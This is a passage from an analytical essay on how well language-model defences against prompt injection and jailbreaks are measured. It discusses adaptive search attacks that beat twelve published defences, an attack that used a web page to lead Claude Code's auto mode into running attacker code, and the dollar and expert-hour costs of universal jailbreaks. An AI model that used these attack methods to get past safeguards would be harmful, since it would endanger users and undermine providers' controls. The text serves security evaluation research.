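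Anthropic kept testing its later releases for prompt injection. In September 2026, it called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on the IPI benchmark. In November, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a single model that the company offers with two levels of safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the model's system card, which again has a section on prompt injection in agents.

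### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer may need to know about failures that happen once in a million queries but be able to test only a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to extrapolate from the small test to the rare failures. Their method relies on differences in how close failed attacks came to succeeding. A model may refuse two queries when a tester sends each one once, even though one has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a harmful reply and the other a 1 in a billion chance. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability and measure it for every query in the small test.

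Most of the danger lies in the few queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple pattern. If a fraction 1/n of all queries score above ψ, then for large n

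log(1/n) ≈ aψ + b

for some constants a and b. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to a larger n.

Under this method, −log p for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the method predicts 10⁻² for the riskiest in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000. From a test of 1,000 queries in which the riskiest fails once in 10,000 tries, the method therefore predicts that a group of 100,000 contains a query that fails once in ten tries.

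For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write as many as 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the actual results for 10,000 to 90,000. They calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful text, which takes a single pass through the model. This took less compute than collecting replies would have.

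The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. On average they were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72 percent and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so a developer who relied on a single forecast could be badly misled. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, against 72 percent for the simpler one. The lower rate is useful because an underestimate could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

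They also forecast the chance that at least one of many queries would produce the harmful text if each got one reply. This uses a more general version of the earlier formula, in which every query i has its own probability:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With 1,000 queries in testing and up to 500,000 in use, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude. The total risk across all queries could be high even when each one was unlikely to work, and system A fails in this way.

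In a smaller experiment that was closer to a real jailbreak test, Jones and colleagues collected at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. The forecasts of the highest probability were much more accurate here, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, and were right 75 percent of the time about whether it would exceed one half. However, a keyword is a crude sign that a reply is useful, and the experiment included only substances for which no query in the first 100 had reached a probability of one half.

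The method assumes that the queries users send come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that the test is large enough for its top ten scores to follow the straight-line pattern. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the line to continue to billions of queries but couldn't afford to test this. They also acknowledge that attackers may change their queries in response to the model, which would break the first assumption. The method seems best suited to a developer who wants to know what will happen when many more people send the same kinds of requests as current users.

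### A tiny rate and a billion uses

Jones and colleagues note that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. If a failure has a one in a billion chance per query, a billion independent queries will produce one failure on average, with a 63 percent chance of at least one. A test of 10,000 queries would almost certainly produce no failures.

Most queries aren't attacks, so multiplying an attack success rate by all uses greatly overestimates the number of successful attacks. If one use in 100,000 exposed an agent to a planted instruction, a billion uses would include 10,000 attacks. At 0.2 percent, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5 in the IPI benchmark, 20 of them would succeed. The share of uses under attack is invented, and real attacks may be weaker than the ones Gray Swan selected, but the calculation shows why a provider could see regular incidents even when the attack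 success rate looks negligible to any one customer.

With indirect injection, the attacker doesn't even have to retry. Anthropic points out in the Opus 5 card that one malicious text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page, the attacker gets 10,000 attempts and, at a 0.2 percent success rate, perhaps 20 successes. If each agent independently has a 0.2 percent chance of obeying, nearly every such page will compromise about 20 agents. If instead one text in 500 works on every agent and the others never work, one page in 500 will compromise all 10,000 agents and the rest will compromise none. The average is the same, but in the second case a provider could go a long time without an incident and then have a very large one.

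## Why fixed tests miss attackers who adapt

A confidence interval applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and attackers have every reason to look for different ones. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to write a malicious email. One of them hijacks an agent 80 percent of the time, and the others never work. A test that samples the 1,000 at random estimates their average success rate, 0.08 percent, but an attacker who finds the one that works will succeed 80 percent of the time.

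If s(x) is the chance that attack x succeeds, a fixed test estimates the average of s(x) over the tester's list. An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds, looking for the largest s(x) among all the attacks they could write. More runs give a better estimate of the average but do little to help estimate the maximum, since the best attack may not resemble anything on the list. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues does estimate a maximum, but only for queries from the same distribution as the test.

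Feedback makes an attacker's search much faster. A thief may need 10,000 tries to open a four-digit combination lock that gives no feedback, but at most 40 if each wheel clicks at the right digit. An attacker gets similar feedback when a model partly complies, or when a filter reveals how suspicious it rated a message. Attempts guided by feedback are not independent, so the formula for repeated tries with a constant chance of success doesn't apply.

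### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers met this problem earlier in programs that label photographs. An adversarial example is a picture altered very slightly so that the program mislabels it. Many researchers tested their proposed defences only against fixed, fairly weak attacks, and stronger attacks soon broke those defences.

Researchers responded by asking for adaptive tests, in which the tester designs the attack for the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and got past every one, even though almost all of the developers had already tried adaptive attacks. Most of the thirteen added no robustness.

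One of the thirteen, k-Winners Take All, shows how a defence can pass a test without being robust. The standard attack calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the program's error, then changes the whole picture slightly in the direction that increases the error most. It repeats this many times. The defence keeps only the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. As a result, tiny changes to the picture make the output jump abruptly, and the calculated direction no longer guides the attack. Pictures that fool the program still exist, and an attacker can search for them with a method that needs only the program's outputs.

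Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. They found that developers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. A developer's statement that a defence survived adaptive attacks is therefore weak evidence unless it describes what the attackers tried. Developers also have a conflict of interest, since a successful attack would undermine their own result.

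The stricter standard seems to have helped. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits it with greatly reducing the number of poor defences that gain attention. The paper names adversarial training, which means training the classifier on attacks, as one of the few defences that kept any advantage.

### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers forgot much of this when attention moved to language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that language-model defences were being tested less well than image defences had been a decade earlier. Researchers were replaying published jailbreaks and injections, or running general-purpose attack programs that took no account of the defence. The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked twelve published defences. The original papers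 had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve.

The attacks by Nasr and colleagues all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate inputs, scores how close each comes to working, keeps the best and uses them to write the next batch. In the search attack, a language model writes the candidates after reading the results of earlier ones, and another model scores them from 1 to 10. Nasr and colleagues note that with only a yes or no instead of a graded score, the method would amount to random search. Another version also uses reinforcement learning to update the attacking model based on what works.

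The search used scenarios from AgentDojo, a public set of tasks for testing prompt injection against agents. The results below are for agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a single template that comes with AgentDojo. Both rates are shares of scenarios, and the last column excludes scenarios where the search never succeeded.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
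|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text to trust | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 0% | 71% | 46 |
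| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 20 |

Some of these defences did badly even against the fixed attack. Spotlighting barely improved on having no defence, although the same attack succeeded only 1 percent of the time when Nasr and colleagues combined Spotlighting with a different model. PIGuard and MELON better show what a fixed test can miss, because both stopped the fixed attack every time but failed against the search in most scenarios.

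The template never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so all eight set-ups got the same score on the fixed test. But the search succeeded in 75 percent of scenarios with no defence, 47 percent with Spotlighting and 81 percent with Protect AI.

Part of the gap between the two columns comes from repeated attempts rather than adaptation. The search could query the system up to 800 times per scenario, and an attacker who sent the same template 800 times would also have beaten the fixed rate. But most successful searches needed far fewer queries, and repetition seems unlikely to explain why the search found attacks that worked on GPT-5 Mini in most scenarios when the template never did.

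The other five defences did no better:

- MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist injections. Its developers reported a 2 percent success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the search reached 96 percent.
- StruQ, which also relies on training against injections, failed in every case tested.
- Circuit Breakers relies on training against jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning broke it on 100 percent of a standard set of harmful requests.
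- RPO adds a protective prompt that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks. The success rate was 98 percent.
- Data Sentinel checks incoming text by testing whether it distracts a second model from repeating a secret key. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. The new attacks got past it every time and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80 percent accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

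Data Sentinel also shows why it matters how long an attacker keeps trying. The attacking model's early attempts were simple and all scored badly. Partway through, it found a few inputs that got partly past the defence and quickly refined them into one that worked. A tester who stopped during the early attempts would have recorded another near-zero attack success rate.

Attackers also do better when they know how a defence works. The search beat MELON in 76 percent of scenarios on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B when the attacking model had no details of the defence, and in 95 percent when it had them. Security engineers usually assume that attackers will eventually learn the design, so the 95 percent figure is safer to plan with.

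Nasr and colleagues left out an important group of defences in which the agent decides on its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, an injection is guaranteed to fail against such an agent because the agent reads it too late to change the plan. These agents can do fewer kinds of work, since many tasks depend on what the agent reads along the way. The results are evidence against twelve particular defences and the way their developers tested them, but they don't show that every defence will fail.

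### Zero in 720, then three in five

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for approval before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approved 93 percent of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention to them. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would be the default for most individual and team users (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

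Anthropic had paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode. Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, or against two other Claude models. Willison (2026), who quotes this result in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, said he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation.

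Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes as wunderwuzzi, tested the result against a targeted attack. His *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) reports success rates of 60 to 80 percent against the same model in the same mode. The attack used a web page to lead the agent through steps that each looked reasonable and ended with the agent running the attacker's code. In *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff*, Cornelißen (2026) notes that a second researcher also got past auto mode, by a quite different method, and that the zero percent in the test and the 80 percent in the attack are both correct.

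Rehberger's sample is very small. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main attack succeeded in three of five runs, and that two versions of a variant succeeded in three of five and four of five. The Wilson interval for three in five runs from about 23 to 88 percent, and for four in five from about 38 to 96 percent. Pooled as one attack, the fifteen runs give ten successes and an interval of 42 to 85 percent. These results can't show whether the attack works half the time or four times in five, and they don't support ranking the three versions.

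Five runs are enough to show that the attack often works. An attack with a true success rate of 4 percent would succeed in three or more of them only about 6 times in 10,000.

The two results are compatible because they estimate different things. The zero in 720 is evidence that attacks like those of Trajectory Labs rarely succeed; as explained earlier, the cautious upper bound is about 4 percent of such scenarios. Rehberger's result is evidence that a skilled person who sets out to beat auto mode can find a method that usually works. If one scenario in 1,000 were vulnerable, a random sample of 72 would contain no vulnerable scenario 93 percent of the time, but Rehberger was not sampling at random. His success rates are for finished attacks and leave out the work of developing them. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes him calling the results "representative for a motivated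 attack, but not comprehensive".

People also disagree about what kind of attack this was. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepted a reader's point that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the agent never followed malicious instructions from the website. Willison calls it a "confused environment attack" because the danger lay in the environment where the agent worked. On that reading, the attack falls outside what Trajectory Labs set out to measure, and the zero for prompt injection stands. But that zero doesn't show that the product is safe, since the user's computer still ran a stranger's code and attackers aren't limited to the kind of attack being tested.

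Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. The Next Web quotes his paraphrase of the company's position, that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and no guarantee of security. That is a fair description of a classifier, but more modest than what the company's staff had been saying. Rehberger cites a post in which Boris Cherny of Anthropic said layered defences could reduce the success rate of unseen indirect injections to approximately zero. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps.

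That decision may still be reasonable. In another test that Willison describes, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous approval request during their work, and only 13.6 percent refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89 percent of those actions, which makes it much the better choice for somebody whose alternative is approving actions manually. But Rehberger's fifteen runs matter more than the 720 when deciding whether to run the agent on a computer that holds valuable passwords.

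### How published tests age

A test set gets easier after publication because developers can train on its attacks, or on others very like them. A filter that blocked the exact wording of 100 published attacks would reduce their success rate to zero, but a reworded attack might still get through. Nasr and colleagues observe that a system that has learned the known cases too closely can still be partly useful in most areas of machine learning. In security, however, attackers will move to the cases it hasn't learned.

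Attackers can also read public test sets. If a company announces that its agent resists every attack in one of them, attackers learn which attacks to skip.

The AgentDojo template has probably aged in this way. It still worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 30 percent of scenarios but never on GPT-5 Mini, even though the search broke the undefended GPT-5 Mini three times in four. It isn't known whether OpenAI trained on that template or on similar text. Either way, a chart of the template's success rate against successive models would show a fall to zero, and the problem would appear to have gone away.

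Old attacks are still worth keeping. A developer who reruns them after every update will notice if a weakness that was fixed has come back. For that purpose it doesn't matter that the attacks are familiar.

### Better tests, and what each one misses

Keeping scenarios secret from developers prevents them from training on the test. Trajectory Labs did this, which makes its zero more credible than a zero on a public set. But a scenario can be new to the developer without being designed to defeat its safeguard, so somebody still has to search for attacks that do. Secrecy also becomes less effective as the test is reused. A company that tries twenty versions of a classifier on the same hidden scenarios and keeps the best is fitting the classifier to the test, even if nobody there ever reads a scenario.

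Live competitions bring in people who search for attacks that work. Nasr and colleagues ran one with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Both the participants and an automated search attacked 29 of the same scenarios. In each one, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69 percent of them. The comparison favours the crowd, since it sets hundreds of people against a single run of the search. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75 percent and the other two did worse than the search.

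Competitions are much better at finding attacks than at measuring how often they succeed. Against an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3 percent of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8 percent succeeded with the PromptGuard filter. The gap probably arose because the two challenges drew different people or different amounts of effort, and because some participants sent in many copies of whatever was working, not because the filter helped the attackers. The success rate per submission depends on who takes part. Once a contest ends, its attacks become another fixed set, like the Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks described earlier, and start to go out of date.

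Automated attackers can test every new version of a system at modest cost. Adaptive attacks now seem at least partly automatable, although Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate them because each defence needs its own attack. For their reinforcement learning attacks, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model the description of each defence from its developers' paper and let it adapt by itself. People still chose which type of attack to use and how to score it. Their search-based method used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write attacks, and a newer model would probably do better. However, as with OpenAI's GPT-Red, a system trained against one automated attacker may mostly become resistant to that attacker.

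Whichever method testers use, they can report what the attacker knew about the defence, what feedback they got, how many queries they made and how long they worked. Readers learn more about adaptive attackers from "three specialists who knew the design failed after two weeks" than from "none of 720 attempts succeeded", even though the first result contains no percentage. These details would also help readers avoid mistaking the failure of a weak attack for evidence of a strong defence.

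Nasr and colleagues go further and argue that testers shouldn't limit the attacker's computing power. If a cluster of ordinary chips can break a defence in a day, they don't consider it secure. This seems right for judging whether a defence is robust in principle. An owner whose likely attackers are amateurs could reasonably accept a defence that falls short of this standard, and Nasr and colleagues say that filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

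### Can anyone reproduce an adaptive test?

Adaptive results are hard to reproduce and compare. Anyone who reruns a fixed set of attacks should get about the same success rate, but an adaptive result depends on who attacked, how inventive they were and when they gave up. Suppose one team breaks a defence in 90 percent of scenarios and another breaks a rival defence in 60 percent. The second defence may be stronger, or the second team may have been less skilled. Nasr and colleagues say their numbers are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they followed each defence's original test procedure. They add that automated attacks vary a lot from one run to the next.

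The search for an adaptive attack may be hard to repeat, but the attack it finds usually isn't. Tramèr and colleagues released the code for all their attacks and offered to share it with the developers of all thirteen defences. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied, and all of them acknowledged that the attacks worked. Others can't check a failed attempt in the same way, because it may only mean that the attackers didn't think of the right attack. A low success rate for adaptive attacks should therefore carry less weight than a high one, and how much less depends on the effort that went into the attacks.

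The objection also depends on the fixed rate being worth comparing. GPT-5 Mini's eight results on the AgentDojo template are comparable, but they are all zero, so they can't help anyone choose between the seven defences.

People who need a ranking can fix the attacker instead of the attacks, by giving the same search program the same number of queries against every system. The AgentDojo results come close to this, and they suggest that PIGuard was the hardest of the seven defences to beat on Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74 to 39 percent. The ranking holds only for that attacker, and it also changed with the model. On GPT-5 Mini the same search had slightly less success against Spotlighting than against PIGuard, although Spotlighting made almost no difference on Gemini.

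## Measuring what an attack costs

Evaluators can measure the attacker's effort instead of the success rate, as the query counts for the AgentDojo search did. A system's owner can then ask how much money, time or skill an attack takes, and whether any likely attacker has that much. NIST's aim of making attacks require more resources than attackers have depends on answering these questions.

### Effort in place of time

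Engineers often measure reliability by time to failure. A pump might run for 10,000 hours on average before it breaks. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed effort to the next breach as the equivalent measure for security. Time is a poor measure of security because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach, and because attackers may do most of their work elsewhere, for example by studying a similar system. A bribe also takes almost no time, but its chance of success depends on its size. Effort was meant to cover money, time and the attacker's skill and experience.

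If E is the effort that the next breach takes, the security function

R(e) = P(E > e)

gives the chance that the system survives an attack of effort e. In the simplest model, every further hour of attack has the same chance of success, so R(e) = exp(−e/m), where m is the average effort to a breach. A system with an average of 100 hours has a 90 percent chance of surviving ten hours of attack and a 37 percent chance of surviving 100.

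The analogy holds in that both measures give a probability under stated conditions. The analogy also separates the effort a system can withstand from the effort attackers will make, which depends on who they are and what they want.

The analogy with reliability breaks down because attackers act deliberately. They try their most promising ideas first, so their chance of success per hour should fall as they run out of good ones. But they also learn from failure, which should raise it. Littlewood and colleagues thought the two effects might roughly cancel out, and that only experiments could settle the question. Attackers also invent methods that nobody had listed, so there is no fixed set of inputs to sample from. After the first breach, the next may take almost no effort, because the same weakness still works. Some systems might survive unlimited effort, in which case the average effort to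 a breach is infinite.

Another question is whether many small attacks are equivalent to a few large ones. In the simplest model, 100 people who each try for an hour are as dangerous as one person who tries for 100 hours, but that seems doubtful.

Littlewood and colleagues concluded that they were far from a theory that could quantify the security of particular systems. In *Towards operational measures of computer security*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) then used two experiments to investigate the problems of measuring effort and reward. Those problems have arisen again with language models.

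### Putting a price on a jailbreak

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that ranks models by what it costs to find a universal jailbreak. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They wrote 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyber. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on at least 75 percent of one domain's requests (54 of 72), which is a looser standard than working on nearly all of them.

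The team assembled 1,500 candidate jailbreaks from 67 known building blocks. A program combined the blocks at random for 1,000 of them, and one experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500. The team first tested every candidate on eight requests per domain. Candidates that worked on at least half advanced to 24 new requests, and those that worked on at least half of the new requests advanced to all 72.

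All the models received the same candidates through their developers' paid interfaces, without tools, and the same automated judges scored the replies. The settings differed slightly in the first stage, where Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning level and the other two ran at a high one. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this should have favoured the two models at the high level, which did worse.

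| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The prices are for an attacker who has a good tool but no judgement about how to use it. Against Grok 4.5, 6 percent of the random candidates were universal in at least one domain, compared with 77 percent of the expert's. Someone with that expert's experience would usually need to try only one or two candidates to find a universal one.

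FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says an attack on Grok that worked across every domain cost $58. The technical report doesn't support this, because the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. The announcement also puts the cost for Grok in the cyber domain at $24, while the technical report estimates $206.

The two cyber prices probably come from different calculations. One divides the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found. The other estimates what an attacker who needs only one jailbreak would pay, roughly as

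cost = price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate

This estimate adjusts for near-duplicate jailbreaks and includes the cost of checking that a jailbreak is reliable, which takes 103 attempts. Excluding biology, it puts the cost of a universal jailbreak at $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. The claim that both models broke for under $300 therefore holds for the average but not for this estimate. An attacker who skipped the quick first screen would pay up to $954 for Grok and $6,200 for Gemini. Grok was the cheapest to break under every set of assumptions that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is much more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

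The formula prices each attempt at what the developer charges for using the model, so doubling that price would double the measured cost of an attack without improving the safeguards. Oddly, raising the threshold for a universal jailbreak above 75 percent lowers the estimated cost, partly because a higher threshold takes fewer attempts to confirm.

### What "over $14,000" means

When no candidate works, the rule of 3/n described earlier gives the bound. If none of 1,000 random candidates is universal, then with 95 percent confidence at most about 0.3 percent of all such candidates are universal, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average to find one. Timm and colleagues estimate that such a search would cost at least $14,200.

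This is a bound on the average, although the technical report describes it as the least an attacker would have to spend. In a random search with a constant chance of success, about 63 percent of attackers succeed before spending the average amount. The same $14,200 figure appears wherever the search found nothing, including for Grok and Gemini in biology, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than Sol, or whether either has better biological safeguards than Grok.

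The biology result has another weakness. When people checked a sample of the replies, they found that the automated judges had missed 20 of 60 successful jailbreaks in biology. If the judges missed a third of successes for every candidate, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would score about 67 percent on average, below the 75 percent needed to pass. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because ten of the expert's candidates passed in biology against the older Grok 4.3, but the judges may still have missed some universal jailbreaks. The report acknowledges that the judges missed successes (24 percent overall) but argues that this doesn't affect the comparison between models.

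Timm and colleagues also acknowledge that they left out adaptive attacks and did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. They note that their prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and so exclude the labour of building them. They describe their standard as a minimum, since a model can pass and still be insecure. A model that fails lacks defences that its competitors already use.

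### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the effort an attack takes by how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two unnamed systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, in tests of biological misuse. The experts took 10 minutes to break the first system and over 7 hours to break the second, about 40 times as long.

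Each figure is the time to one success, so chance could have played a large part. Under the simplest model from 1993, a single search that takes 7 hours is compatible with an average anywhere from about 2 to 277 hours. The evidence that the systems differ is stronger, because if both had the same average, their times would differ by a factor of 40 or more only about 5 percent of the time.

Part of the gap arose because the experts broke the first system with a publicly known weakness but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second. If they had published that jailbreak, the next team might have broken the second system in minutes too.

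*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of AISI's red team, reports that jailbreaking a model took 5 hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also found that models with openly published weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. By then, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

The more recent figures are harder to compare. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that Davies's team had taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. In June, AISI told Anthropic that within a few hours it had broken Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards for single questions. After about two more days, AISI's jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of an attack by an agent, but not reliably for a complete attack. AISI warned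 that these times do not measure Fable 5's relative robustness, because the testing period was short and it had to adapt its methods a lot.

Comparing seven hours in 2025 with six in 2026 therefore doesn't show that progress has stopped. The tests covered different harms and perhaps used different standards of success. The testers have also had more practice and better tools, so an hour of their work may now achieve more.

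### A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak

A bug bounty pays outsiders for weaknesses they find. Anthropic ran two with Gray Swan to test Fable 5's cyber safeguards. By June 5, 2026, the public one had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took on the order of 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but two people found jailbreaks for single tasks, both among the simpler ones.

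Participants in the public contest attacked Claude Opus 4.8, which had safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. A smaller private contest on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Participants had no programmatic access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards had blocked them.

If every hour had the same chance of producing a universal jailbreak, finding none in 1,000 hours would imply, with 95 percent confidence, an average of at least 330 hours per jailbreak. But the attempts averaged about 36 seconds each. If 500 people had each spent two hours, the contest would mostly show how well the safeguards resist a person's first two hours of effort, since many participants would have had the same early ideas. It would probably miss an attack that takes one specialist two weeks to develop.

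The specialists got further. Trajectory Labs found a method that made the protected Opus 4.8 exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, one of the harder tasks. The company had developed the method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the final version. The method was not universal. Another company, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task without success.

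Anthropic counts thousands of hours of red teaming across all these groups without a universal jailbreak. This is good evidence that the safeguards are hard to break universally, though there is also good evidence, from AISI's result, that experts can partly break them within hours. Anthropic itself expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, which is more modest than the bounty figures might suggest.

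Testers may not have enough time to measure how long a system can withstand attack. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. A three-day test can't show that a system would withstand ten days of attack.

### When an attack pays

An attack's cost means little without an estimate of what the attacker stands to gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal wants to hijack email agents and have them buy gift cards. Developing the attack takes an expert 45 hours at $200 an hour, or $9,000. Each malicious email costs 1 cent to send, 0.2 percent of them succeed, and each success brings in $50. The average email therefore brings in 10 cents, or 9 cents after the cost of sending it, and the criminal recovers the $9,000 after 100,000 emails. A million emails would make a profit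 of $81,000 after development costs.

The owner of the agents could make this unprofitable in several ways:

- If the share of successful attempts fell to 0.02 percent, the average email would earn 1 cent, exactly what it cost to send. The criminal could never recover the $9,000.
- If development cost ten times as much, the criminal would need a million emails to break even.
- If the provider noticed the attack and blocked it after 50,000 emails, the criminal would lose $4,500, although the agents were no harder to hijack at the start.

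A success rate alone would show only the first of these improvements. Unlike the attack's developer, a criminal who copies the finished attack has no development cost, and so makes money from the first few successes onward, for as long as the attack works.

At the same $200 an hour, AISI's two biological jailbreaks would have cost about $33 and $1,400. The increase is a real improvement, but many people can afford $1,400. The harm to others can also far exceed the attacker's gain. Someone who makes an agent send its owner's resignation letter may gain only amusement, and someone planning a mass killing is not motivated by profit.

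Attackers can also choose which model to use. If Grok 4.5 will do what they need, making Fable 5 ten times harder to break wouldn't raise their costs. The added protection matters more when only the best-protected model is capable enough for the task.

### Why a price needs a date and a buyer

The cost of an attack can fall sharply when someone publishes or automates it. In over 3,700 hours of human red teaming, only one attack fully succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers, an Anthropic defence. In February 2026, AISI reported that an automated attack had beaten the defence. At $200 an hour, 3,700 hours of human red teaming would cost $740,000, but that figure is a poor guide to what the automated attack costs to run.

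Attacks can also become harder again. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Trajectory Labs spent about five days applying the same automated technique to the Fable 5 safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, although it had some success with single questions.

Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that scores how easily an attacker can obtain a technique separately from how easily they can use it. The first score is highest for a public jailbreak and zero for one that takes months of specialist work. The second covers how much effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. A jailbreak could take a year to discover and a minute to use, and a single price would not show this difference.

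Even on a given day, testers learn only the cost of the cheapest attack they found, and someone else may know a cheaper one. A low cost is therefore much stronger evidence of weakness than a high cost is of strength. If FAR.AI can break Gemini 3.1 Pro for $278, the cheapest attack costs at most about that much for anyone with the same tools. The $14,200 for Fable 5 is a lower limit only for people who search in the same random way, and it sets no upper limit.

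The time and money an attack takes also depend on the attacker. A student may have hundreds of free hours and no money, while a government can hire a team for a year. AISI expects a novice would take far longer than its experts took to develop the seven-hour jailbreak, and some novices might never manage it. Someone using a stolen account doesn't pay for the model. An owner who worries about both amateurs and governments needs a separate estimate for each, such as the chance that an amateur succeeds within a weekend and that a team of specialists succeeds within a month.

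## When repeated measurement leads to real improvement

A success rate or an attack cost describes one version of a system at one time. Developers who repeat the measurement hope that each test will expose weaknesses they can fix, and that the next test will show whether the fixes worked. This has clearly helped in some cases, but in others a better score may result more from the test itself than from any improvement in the system's security.

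### The cycle, step by step

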